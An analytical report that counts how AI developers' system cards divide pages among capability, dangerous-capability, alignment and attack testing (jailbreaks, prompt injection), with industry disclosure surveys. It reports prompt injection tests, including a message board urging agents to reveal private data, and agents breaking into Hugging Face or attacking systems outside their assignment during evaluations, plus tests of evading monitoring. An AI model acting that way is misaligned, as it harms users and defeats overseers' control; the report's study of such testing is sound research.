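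OpenAI reported both capability and security testing for o1. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic tested weapons knowledge on a "low-refusal" version and reported whether the model crossed set thresholds, but not how the version with safeguards performed. Google tested only the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, and reported that refusals had become more frequent without giving a rate. Meta summed up its weapons testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence. Bowen and colleagues described the safety evaluation in Alibaba's Qwen-2 card as cursory and found none in DeepSeek's card for DeepSeek-V3.

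Their review covers only dangerous capabilities, so these companies may have published other kinds of jailbreak tests. But it shows that in 2024 a company could report a model's weapons knowledge in some detail without reporting how well the safeguards around that knowledge worked.

### When prompt injection appeared

Prompt injection threatens only models that read material from strangers. One of GPT-4's testers had already connected the model to a web search, a literature search and a tool for checking whether a chemical was for sale. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the tester used GPT-4 to find similar compounds in a commercial catalogue and ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home. This tested for dangerous capability, with the tester acting as the abuser. OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to plant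 instructions in the tools' results.

OpenAI's list of safety evaluations for o1 doesn't mention prompt injection either. Among the OpenAI releases traced from GPT-2 onwards, the *deep research system card* is the first to name prompt injection as a testing target. It covers a later product that searches the web and writes reports, and OpenAI asked outside red-teamers to try prompt injections as well as jailbreaks. Another developer may have published results earlier.

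### How many pages attack testing filled

The table gives approximate page counts for four documents. A page counts as attack testing if it mainly covers attempts to defeat the model or a safeguard. The low figure includes only examples or results, and the high figure adds descriptions of how the red teaming worked. The counts leave out references and appendices but include GPT-4's system card. Sections often begin halfway down a page, so most figures could be off by one page, and the two largest by two.

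| Document | Capability | Harm, bias and dangerous capability | Attack testing | Testers and time disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 report, 2019 | 1 | 6 | 0 on the model; up to 9 on detectors | 4 partner organisations, 9 months |
| Gopher paper, 2021 | 6 | 4 | no section | – |
| GPT-4 report and system card, 2023 | 6 | 16 | 1 to 3 | more than 50 outside experts, 6 months |
| GPT-4o system card, 2024 | at least 3 | 14 | 0 to 2 | more than 100 outside testers, about 4 months |

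The GPT-2 report's single page on capability describes uses of the model, because OpenAI published the benchmark results in a separate paper. The count of nine pages on detectors overstates the security testing, since most of those pages cover ordinary accuracy and only a small part covers evasion.

GPT-4's document is about 100 pages long, and the system card fills roughly 60 of them. Under a broad count, safety took up more than half of the document in 2023, while attack testing took up between 1% and 3%. The 2026 cards' pattern of long safety sections and short attack-testing sections therefore dates back to at least 2023.

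Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the number of outside testers OpenAI disclosed roughly doubled, but the number of pages on attack testing did not increase. Either measure alone would be misleading for that year, because the head count includes people who were exploring capabilities, and four months of work by more than 100 people takes up about as much space as a description of one voice feature.

Jailbreak tests in OpenAI's release documents rose from zero, but security testing in general did not, because OpenAI tested a safeguard against evasion in 2019. The lack of jailbreak tests for GPT-2 is also weak evidence of neglect, since the model had no refusals to break. GPT-4 is a fairer baseline for measuring growth, because by 2023 OpenAI had a model trained to refuse and a public trying to get around the refusals.

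## How Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards divide their pages, 2025 and 2026

GPT-4's report and system card totaled about 100 pages in 2023. In 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer had already gone through three similar cards and glossed over what had changed little since then. Cards of this length have a table of contents with page numbers, so an outsider can measure how a company divides its space without reading every page.

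By this measure, attack testing took up about 7% of the main text in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and about 5% in OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6. Both figures depend on what else each card includes. Anthropic now includes its capability benchmarks in the card, while OpenAI publishes most of its benchmarks elsewhere.

### A worked count: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

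The main text of Anthropic's September card runs from page 11 to page 205, which is 195 pages without the summary, contents list and appendix. In the count below, each section runs from the page given in the contents list to the page before the next section starts. Many sections begin halfway down a page, so any figure could be off by a page or two.

| Chapter and pages | Capability | Dangerous capability | Harmlessness | Alignment | Security | Other |
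|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, 11–13 | – | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, 14–44 | – | 25 | – | – | – | 6 |
| Cyber, 45–58 | – | 6 | 3 | – | 4 | 1 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness, 59–76 | – | – | 18 | – | – | – |
| Agentic safety, 77–89 | – | 2 | 2 | – | 9 | – |
| Alignment, 90–138 | – | 8 | – | 41 | – | – |
| Model welfare, 139–165 | – | – | – | – | – | 27 |
| Capabilities, 166–205 | 40 | – | – | – | – | – |
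| Total | 40 | 41 | 23 | 41 | 13 | 37 |
| Share of 195 pages | 21% | 21% | 12% | 21% | 7% | 19% |

Four of the chapters contain more than one kind of material. In the Responsible Scaling Policy chapter, 16 pages cover tests of biological and chemical capabilities, and 9 cover tests of the model's ability to work autonomously, for example on AI research. The other 6 explain the company's process and update its argument about alignment risk.

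The agentic safety chapter, which covers models that act on a computer, has two pages of harmlessness tests, which check whether the model goes along with malicious requests. Two more pages cover tests on political and commercial influence campaigns. Anthropic ran these on a version of the model without safeguards, so they measure dangerous capability. The last eight pages of the alignment chapter cover tests of how well the model can evade monitoring when told to, which is also a capability. Model welfare doesn't belong to any of the five classes.

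Attack tests take up 13 pages, or 6.7% of the main text. Pages 55 to 58 cover attempts to get past the cyber safeguards, and pages 81 to 89 cover prompt injection. By comparison, an automated audit of the model's behaviour, which is one part of the alignment chapter, takes up 18 pages, and model welfare takes up 27.

The figure of 13 is a low estimate because it excludes pages 61 to 63, which cover the multi-turn tests. Only some of the simulated users in those tests are attackers. Counting all three pages as security testing would raise the total to 16, or 8%.

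The choice of denominator matters more. Attack testing fills about 6% of the whole document, which has at least 210 pages, but 10% of the 128 pages left after removing the capability and welfare chapters from the main text. The 10% figure better shows how Anthropic divides its safety reporting, while the 6% figure is better for comparing attack testing with everything else in the document.

The contents list has a section on the robustness of the cyber safeguards but no heading for attacks on the biological safeguards. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic may have tested those safeguards for the earlier release or mentioned the tests under another heading.

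Counting tests instead of pages makes the card look more weighted towards capability. The capabilities chapter has 34 sections that each report a benchmark or a family of related benchmarks. Six sections cover attack tests: internal and external attacks on the cyber safeguards, outside red teaming for prompt injection, and prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing. That is nearly six to one, compared with about three to one in pages. An attack test gets about two pages on average and a benchmark a little more than one, partly because a benchmark needs less explanation. Three of the coding benchmarks start on the same page.

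### What happens when dangerous-capability tests change class

The 41 pages on dangerous capabilities are about a fifth of the main text, so reclassifying them changes the balance considerably.

| Treatment of the 41 pages | Capability | Security | Capability pages per security page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate class | 40 (21%) | 13 (7%) | 3.1 |
| Added to capability | 81 (42%) | 13 (7%) | 6.2 |
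| Added to security | 40 (21%) | 54 (28%) | 0.7 |

Capability testing can fill six times as many pages as security testing, or fewer pages than security testing, depending on how the sections in the same contents list are classified. The effect is smaller if someone whose subject is computer security moves only the six pages on hacking benchmarks into security, which raises the security share from 7% to 10%.

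The view that safety tests fill most of the leading companies' documents holds for this card only if dangerous-capability tests or model welfare count as safety work. The four classes normally counted as safety total 118 pages, or 61%. Without the dangerous-capability tests, they total 77 pages, or 39%, slightly fewer than the 81 pages that would then count as capability. Adding model welfare to those 77 pages would bring the safety total to 104, just over half the card.

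Anthropic uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, which is a reason to count the tests as safety work. But the better figure for how much of the card measures ability is 81 pages.

### OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, covers a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. It has no general capabilities chapter. The main text is 75 pages long, running from page 5 to page 79, where the last section in the contents list begins. Sections share pages more often than in Anthropic's card, so in the count below, a page shared by two classes counts as half a page for each.

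| Class | Claude Fable 5.1, 195 pages | GPT-5.6, 75 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 40 (21%) | 1.5 (2%) |
| Dangerous capability | 41 (21%) | 35 (47%) |
| Harmlessness | 23 (12%) | 6 (8%) |
| Alignment | 41 (21%) | 19 (25%) |
| Security | 13 (7%) | 4 (5%) |
| Other | 37 (19%) | 9.5 (13%) |

Nearly half of OpenAI's card concerns dangerous capabilities. The company gives 11 pages to biology and chemistry, 11 to cybersecurity, and 11 to self-improvement, meaning the model's ability to speed up AI research. Another two pages cover tests of how well the models can control what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic places its version of that test in the group about evading safeguards, so both cards' pages on it count as dangerous capability here.

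The capability entry for GPT-5.6 contains only HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to medical questions. OpenAI reports it in a health chapter, next to a test of conversations about mental health, while Anthropic reports it in its capabilities chapter. Sorting the tests by chapter alone would classify the same benchmark differently for the two companies.

OpenAI's card also describes attack testing in two places. Less than half of the material is in the robustness chapter, on pages 11 and 12, which covers jailbreaks and prompt injection. The rest, on pages 75 to 77, is about automated red teaming, red teaming by outside testers, and tests of the safeguards by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Attack testing fills three to five pages in total, or 4% to 7% of the card, depending on how one assigns the shared pages.

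Attack testing takes up similar shares of the two companies' system cards, mostly because the companies choose to include different material. Without the capability and welfare pages, the share is 10% for Anthropic and still about 5% for OpenAI. Anthropic also publishes about three times as many pages on attacks. OpenAI describes several safeguards at length, including real-time filters and action against suspicious accounts, but this count puts those descriptions under "Other" because they are not tests.

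Page shares are also a poor guide to how important a company considers a subject. OpenAI opens its card with the six things it most wants readers to know, four of which concern safeguards against misuse. OpenAI says it tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release and used more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) on automated searches for jailbreaks. But the section on automated red teaming takes about one page, the same space given to a check on whether the models accidentally overwrite a user's files and a test of whether they ask before making a purchase.

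### Where the companies print their capability results

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, has no capabilities chapter. By June 2026 the company had added one. A correction notice in its Fable 5 card refers to chapter 8 results from Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which the model runs a simulated vending business. The summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, from April 2026, already reports a large rise in benchmark scores, so Anthropic had probably added the chapter by then.

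This change can lower the attack-testing share even if the testing stays the same. Without the 40 pages of benchmarks, the text of Anthropic's September 2026 card would have been 155 pages long instead of 195, and the same 13 pages on attacks would have made up 8.4% of it instead of 6.7%. To keep the share at 8.4% after adding the benchmarks, Anthropic would have needed more than 16 pages on attacks, about a quarter more.

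A comparison over time should therefore either remove the capabilities chapter from the later cards or add the launch posts to the earlier ones. Removing the chapter is simpler, but it allows attack testing to be compared only with other safety material. Adding the launch posts allows a comparison with capability testing, but web pages have no fixed page length, and their charts may take up more room than the text.

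OpenAI spreads its results over several publications. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its September 2026 model, reports scores for mathematics, abstract puzzles and hacking, as well as new records in science. A separate post covers safety, but its text matches the opening section of the system card, so counting all three documents would count that safety summary twice.

The launch post also gives results from an alignment test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checks whether it attacks parts of the system outside its assignment. According to the post, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The system card gives Sol's rate as 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort, and Astra's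 again as zero. These appear to be two reports of one test under different settings, so a combined count should include it once.

Anthropic's launch posts also mix the two subjects. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) opens by saying that the model leads on nearly all the benchmarks the company tried, then explains the safeguards. When a question touches certain sensitive topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure estimates how often the safeguards will interrupt customers, but it doesn't measure whether an attacker can get past the safeguards.

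Adding a launch post for each company, with an assumed length of ten printed pages all on capability, would raise capability from 21% to 24% of Anthropic's combined text and from 2% to 14% of OpenAI's. Attack testing would fall from 6.7% to 6.3% at Anthropic and from 5.3% to 4.7% at OpenAI.

OpenAI's card would need about 17 pages of benchmark results to match the capability share in Anthropic's. Its attack-testing share would then be a little over 4%. Where a company prints its benchmarks therefore affects its capability share much more than its attack-testing share, because attack testing takes up so little of the text. Moving the benchmarks does not explain the low share of attack testing in these cards, but it could explain small changes from one card to the next.

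### How the pages changed from card to card

Page counts for two other cards allow a rough comparison over time. A reader counted 65 of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card's 147 pages on alignment and 7 on agentic safety. In the PDF edition of the GPT-6 Astra card, robustness reportedly takes up pages 13 to 16, alignment pages 20 to 42, and monitorability, which is how well people or programs can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes while reasoning, pages 43 to 70. Both sets of figures are unconfirmed, so they support conclusions only about large differences.

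The table compares whole chapters because the figures for Sonnet 4.5 and Astra are not broken down further. Its numbers therefore differ from the counts by class.

| Card | Pages counted | Alignment, including monitorability | Agentic safety (Claude) or robustness (GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 147 | 65 (44%) | 7 (5%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 195 | 49 (25%) | 13 (7%) |
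| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 75 | 17 (23%) | 2 (3%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | total not established | 51 | 4 |

At Anthropic, the agentic safety chapter nearly doubled in a year, while the alignment chapter lost about a quarter of its pages. Excluding the capabilities chapter from the later card makes the growth in agentic safety clearer, from 5% to 8% of the text, and alignment still falls, from 44% to 32%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if alignment testing had kept growing while attack testing lagged behind, but two cards from each company are too few to establish a trend.

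Some of the alignment material may have moved to another document, though. Anthropic's September card has a short section updating its case on alignment risk, and the full case is in its August Risk Report. The cards could therefore have fewer pages on alignment even if the company had written just as much about it. Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5.1 also belong to different model lines, so part of the difference may come from their intended uses.

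OpenAI's two cards fit the claim about alignment better. From the July card to the September card, for Astra, the robustness chapter doubled to four pages and the pages on alignment and monitorability tripled. There were about 8 pages on alignment and monitorability for each page on robustness in July, and nearly 13 in September. Monitorability alone fills 28 pages in the Astra card. But the July card has about as much attack testing in its safeguards chapter as in its robustness chapter, and if the Astra card does too, the four pages understate how much attack testing it contains.

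Page counts also need a date, because OpenAI changed the Astra card several times after publishing it on 3 September. It revised the alignment section on 9 September, added an appendix on two more models on 22 September, and added another on a line of always-on agents a week later. The longer late-September card covers three models and a product, so a low share of attack testing in it would not mean the same thing as in a card for one model.

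System cards can get shorter as well as longer. Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 has 319 pages, while the contents list of its September card for Fable 5.1 ends at about page 210. Page references in Digital Applied (2026), an agency's summary of the June card, suggest that much of the cut came between the results for prompt injection in coding and those for FrontierCode, a coding benchmark. The summary places these results on pages 95 and 256, a gap of 161 pages. In the September card, the same two subjects start on pages 84 and 168, a gap of 84 pages.

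Most of the pages between those two points in the September card cover alignment and model welfare. If the June card followed the same order, as its chapter numbers suggest, Anthropic cut those subjects much more than the material before them, which includes nearly all the attack tests. The attack-testing share could then have risen because the rest of the card got shorter. For example, 13 pages on attacks would be 4% of a 319-page card and 6% of a 210-page one.

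If a system card gets longer and the share of its pages about attacks stays the same, the number of those pages rises. The number of pages is the better measure of whether a company reports more attack tests than it used to, while the share is better for judging whether attack testing grew relative to other work.

At OpenAI, the number and share of pages on attack testing have probably both risen slightly since 2023. The GPT-4 documents had one to three such pages, out of roughly 60 in the system card (2% to 5%). The GPT-5.6 card has three to five out of 75 (4% to 7%). The comparison leaves out GPT-4's separate technical report, where OpenAI printed the benchmark results, because the newer card has no equivalent.

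Anthropic's November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 appears to keep the layout of September's Fable 5.1 card. The section numbers that Mowshowitz's review gives for biological risks, cyber, harmlessness, agentic safety and prompt injection match those in the earlier card. The sections may still differ in length, but the matching numbers make comparing these two cards more reliable than comparing cards from before and after Anthropic added the capabilities chapter.

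### What the attack tests cover

Six of Anthropic's nine pages on prompt injection are divided by what the model is doing when it encounters hidden instructions. Three cover coding, two cover browsing and one covers computer use, in which the model operates a screen, mouse and keyboard. Of the other three pages, two cover outside red teaming and one is an introduction. The four pages on cyber safeguards are one page of introduction, one on internal tests and two on external tests.

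Coding may get extra space because it is a major commercial use of these models and coding agents often have access to valuable files and passwords, not necessarily because those agents are the most exposed. Anthropic was already testing coding heavily in June. Digital Applied reports that adaptive attackers given 200 tries at each scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

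OpenAI's July card reports a multi-turn jailbreak test that uses strategies from the company's own red-team exercises. OpenAI ran the test on the model alone, without the product's protective filters. The September card includes a similar test and adds a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cyberattacks. Half of those prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the test can show whether Astra's resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

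OpenAI also dropped two older prompt injection tests, one on connected services and one on search and software tools, because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. In a count of the card's tests, this would appear as a loss of coverage.

Astra's measured improvement varies across the remaining tests of prompt injection. On OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. On a set of 1,810 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 tries would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three.

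The internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used in training, so a larger gain there is unsurprising. The two results also measure different things, since one is an average per attack and the other is based on 15 tries by the attacker. The external set covers coding, computer use and the use of software tools. It is close in size to the 1,804-attack set in Anthropic's card and may be another version of it, which would make it one of the few attack tests that both companies report.

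At least one of OpenAI's attack tests is in the alignment chapter. An agent working on a browsing task finds a simulated message board with posts that urge it to reveal private information or approve access it should not give. GPT-5.6 Sol used the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra used it in 27% and never followed them. Under the sorting rule, this is a test of prompt injection because the posts are instructions planted in material the model reads, though OpenAI presents it as a study of unintended communication between agents. Moving it to security would add about a page to attack testing in the Astra card, where the robustness chapter is four pages long.

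## What the rest of the industry reports: shared benchmarks, leaderboards and shorter model cards

Anthropic and OpenAI are no longer the only companies that publish long accounts of dangerous-capability testing. Meta published about one page on such tests in 2025 and more than fifty in 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a major model in July 2025 without any safety results and has since published increasingly long model cards. Google splits its results between short model cards and longer separate reports. But as of mid-2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France had published almost nothing about the dangerous capabilities of their newest models.

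The change has therefore spread beyond two companies, but not to the whole industry. It is harder to tell how far attack testing has spread, because the large surveys of AI documentation mostly count other things.

### Seven models and eighteen benchmarks

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has two tables showing which benchmark results developers reported for seven well-known models. The first covers nine capability benchmarks: general knowledge (MMLU), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), coding (SWE-bench Verified), questions about images (MMMU), abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), research mathematics (FrontierMath), customer service with software tools (τ²-bench) and a broad expert exam (Humanity's Last Exam).

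The second covers nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, SimpleQA for factual accuracy and Toxic WildChat for toxic replies. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are sets of harmful requests that testers usually combine with jailbreaks. Cybench tests hacking skill, WMDP tests knowledge that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and MakeMePay and MakeMeSay test whether a model can manipulate another model.

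| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Safety and responsible-AI benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with more than two results in the second table. Only GPT-5.2 has a StrongREJECT result, so readers can't use developers' scores on that benchmark to compare it with the other six models.

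The capability table also has gaps. Stanford HAI writes that almost all leading developers report results on these benchmarks, but four models account for 30 of the 36 entries, and the other three developers reported few results or none. The benchmarks are a shared standard mainly among OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

A developer with empty cells may still have tested its models, as Stanford HAI acknowledges. For example, most of the 13 pages on attacks in Anthropic's September 2026 card cover tests by the company itself or by outside firms, and these tests would not fill any cells in the second table.

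### Which of the benchmarks measure security

Stanford HAI classifies HarmBench, Cybench, StrongREJECT and WMDP as measures of security, which it defines as protection "against cyber threats and misuse". Cybench and WMDP loosely fit that definition, since both concern misuse. But they measure a model's skill or knowledge, so under the sorting rule they are dangerous-capability evaluations.

That leaves HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which count as security tests only when the tester adds jailbreaks. A developer could report results for the other seven benchmarks without ever testing its model against an attacker. Even if every cell in the second table were full, at most 14 of the 63 would concern resistance to attack.

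The table also appears to miss some results for Grok 4.1. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, lists WMDP and Cybench among the tests in the model's card, and VentureBeat reports a MakeMeSay result. Adding these three entries would give Grok 4.1 as many as Claude Opus 4.5 and raise the total from 5 to 8 of 63, or 13%.

None of the three would add evidence about security. Grok played the attacker in MakeMeSay, so its 0% score shows that it failed to manipulate the other model. VentureBeat wrongly describes the score as a sign that Grok resists manipulation.

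Using newer documents would change the table again. Meta reports Cybench results for Muse Spark, its 2026 model, so replacing Llama 4 Maverick with that model would give Meta an entry. A later xAI card, for Grok 4.6, still includes WMDP, but its cyber section lists CyberGym, CVE-Bench, SecureCodeReview and HackerBench, but not Cybench. Google used WMDP for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro the Future of Life Institute lists newer biology benchmarks and Google's own hacking challenges.

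Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% on a 35-challenge version of Cybench, counting one attempt per challenge, so developers have little reason to keep using Cybench. As they move to harder tests, a table with a fixed list of benchmarks will have more empty cells even though testing continues.

### Surveys of hundreds of models

Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 sources that appeared after release. They looked for seven kinds of social impact: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who label data or moderate content. Of the 183 later sources, 152 came entirely from outsiders, 13 entirely from developers, and 18 from developers who compared their own model with others.

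Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and rigorously than developers did. Developers often left out other subjects that only they could report on reliably, such as where the training data came from and what the training cost.

Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute from their numerical data because those evaluations mostly concern subjects other than social impact, such as biosecurity. If a developer moved staff from bias tests to biosecurity tests, the survey would record only the decline in bias testing. The fall in social-impact reporting is therefore compatible with the growth of safety material in the leading companies' cards.

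Ordinary model cards are much less detailed than those of the leading companies. Mamirov and colleagues checked a sample of 100 cards from Hugging Face for 11 categories of information and judged whether each was detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, about 60% on bias and about 20% on interpretability (how a model arrives at its answers).

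Mamirov and colleagues summarise this by saying that safety-critical categories often fall below 50%. That is too strong for safety evaluation and bias, which most cards at least mention. The evidence better supports the finding that the cards often cover both subjects superficially.

They also scored the documentation of 50 models with an automated system, in which three language models judged the text found for each item by majority vote. The documentation lost the most points on deception (148 of a possible 200, or 74%), hallucinations (124, or 62%) and child safety (116, or 58%). Each of these items is worth four points per model. Jailbreak resistance also had a large gap.

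*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All but two had a model card, and 376 (75%) had fields specifically about safety. The researchers then searched the documentation for safety-related terms from a US government risk framework.

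| Subject | Models whose documentation has at least one matching term |
|---|---|
| Information security | 288 (58%) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers | 256 (51%) |
| Harmful bias | 183 (37%) |

Security comes first in this count, well ahead of bias. But the researchers counted words, not tests, so a card that warns in one sentence that the model could help with cyberattacks counts the same as a card with ten pages of attack results. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often give general warnings without describing a test procedure, observed failures or the attack conditions that make the model less safe. The 500 models also include many versions from the same developers, so a standard paragraph that a company copies from card to card can count dozens of times.

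The amount of safety vocabulary in a model card depended on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained relatively few. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. This matters for anyone who wants to weight developers by use, because Qwen models made up 19% of the 500, so one of the most widely used families of open models is also among those with the least written about safety.

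The Foundation Model Transparency Index, another Stanford project, scores developers on what they disclose. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The main gaps were in disclosure about training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release.

The index has 100 indicators that cover everything from data to distribution, and Reuel and colleagues note that it treats risk evaluations only in aggregate. The fall therefore does not show that security reporting declined. A company could double its pages on attack testing and still lose points by saying less about its training data. The average can also change when the index adds companies or revises its indicators.

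xAI's results show how much the choice of method matters. Grok 4.1 has no entries in either Stanford table. xAI's documentation scores about 80% in Mamirov and colleagues' automated assessment, among the highest of any developer, while most developers score below 60%. The Future of Life Institute gives the company a D− for risk assessment. The Stanford tables record results on selected benchmarks, the automated assessment records whether a subject has substantive text, and the institute's panel of seven experts grades the quality of the testing and how much of it outsiders do.

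### Page counts for seven other developers

In July 2025, and again in its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute recorded which pages of each company's documents cover dangerous capabilities. The table below adds up those pages. Some cover tests of deception or other alignment problems, which the institute groups with dangerous capabilities.

| Developer | Model in the July 2025 edition | Pages | Model in the July 2026 edition | Pages |
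|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 10, nearly all in a separate report |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | Muse Spark | 56 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | no card | Grok 4.1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0 | V4 | 0 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM-4 | 0 | GLM-5 | 0 |
| Alibaba | not covered | – | Qwen 3.5 Max | 0 |
| Mistral | not covered | – | Mistral Large 3 | 0 |

In a similar count that leaves out alignment, Anthropic fell from 36 pages for Claude Opus 4 to 34 for Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI rose from 16 for o3 to 17 for GPT-5.5. The growth between these two editions therefore came almost entirely from Meta, with a little from xAI and Google. In July 2025, Meta and xAI were far behind the two leading companies.

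The Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment and Google a C+, although Meta's account was more than five times as long as Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI also received a C+, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral received an F. The grade also covers outside testing, controlled trials with human participants and rewards for people who report flaws.

Neither edition counts pages on resistance to attack. The Google, Meta and xAI documents contain some evidence about it, but not enough to calculate a security share like those for Anthropic and OpenAI.

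### Google: short cards and separate reports

Google DeepMind keeps its model cards short by design, describing them on its *Model cards* page as "simple, structured overviews". It published or updated at least five between 2 September and 5 November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October. It puts its full evaluation results in separate safety reports, which it says the cards summarise. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card has about one page on dangerous capabilities and refers readers to the report for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for details. Measuring only the card would miss about nine-tenths of the material.

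A short card can also divide its space in much the same way as a longer one. In 2025, dangerous-capability tests took up 8 of the 17 pages in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, or 47%. The share was 51% in OpenAI's card for o3, which was almost twice as long, and 30% in Anthropic's 122-page card for Claude 4.

The tests resemble those of the two leading companies. Google measured hacking ability with 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. It then added harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold, an early warning, but not the critical level of ability defined in its safety framework.

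Three outside firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, also tested Google's models before release. Google gave them versions without the safeguards relevant to what they were testing. Such tests do not cover the missing safeguards, so the number of outside testers can rise without any increase in security testing.

Google has sometimes published model cards late. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available to the public before it had one. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no card. By July, Google had published the card and the Future of Life Institute had counted its pages. A survey in early April would have recorded no safety testing for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Google said it had already tested the model.

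### Meta: from one page to fifty-six

In 2025, Meta wrote that experts had designed tests of weapons and hacking risks for Llama 4, but it gave no results and few details. Its report on Muse Spark a year later has 19 pages on chemical and biological risks, 16 on cyber risks and 21 on loss of control. The loss of control section combines tests of AI research ability with tests of misaligned behaviour.

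Meta also tested a version of Muse Spark trained without the usual refusals. It concluded that the model reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The second conclusion depends on the safeguards holding up against people trying to bypass them. A high score for dangerous capability therefore gave Meta a reason to test security, as it did for OpenAI with Astra.

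Meta commissioned some attack testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, HandshakeAI tested the model's robustness against jailbreaks, and Scale AI tested its resistance to harmful requests. At least six other firms worked on weapons, cyber risks or alignment instead. Meta's own cyber section includes refusal tests as well as hacking tests.

Meta's increase also reflects a change in document type. The Llama 4 card was a web page accompanying a download, while the Muse Spark document is a dedicated safety and preparedness report. Part of the growth from 1 page to 56 may come from new testing, and part may come from writing up testing that the company had previously mentioned in a sentence. The second explanation is plausible because, according to the Llama 4 card, tests did take place.

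### xAI: a late start and longer cards

In July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4, like earlier versions, without publicly disclosing any safety testing. At a summit in Seoul the year before, xAI and other companies had committed to being open about their risk assessments. xAI then published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August. Its tests included four biology and chemistry benchmarks, WMDP's cyber questions and Cybench.

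xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, sorts tests into "abuse potential", "concerning propensities" and "dual-use capabilities". These correspond roughly to harmlessness and security, alignment, and dangerous capability. The card includes attack testing. Mamirov and colleagues found that it concentrates heavily on refusals and adversarial robustness, and The Decoder reports that Grok 4.1 blocked almost all harmful prompts in chat, even when users tried jailbreaks. For a card with so little text, this may be a larger share than in Anthropic's.

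xAI also tested a filter that screens requests about weapons. According to VentureBeat, the filter missed 0.00% of restricted chemistry requests and 0.03% of restricted biology requests. Figures this low are hard to interpret without knowing whether anyone had disguised the requests. If nobody had, they measure how much the filter covers and belong with harmlessness.

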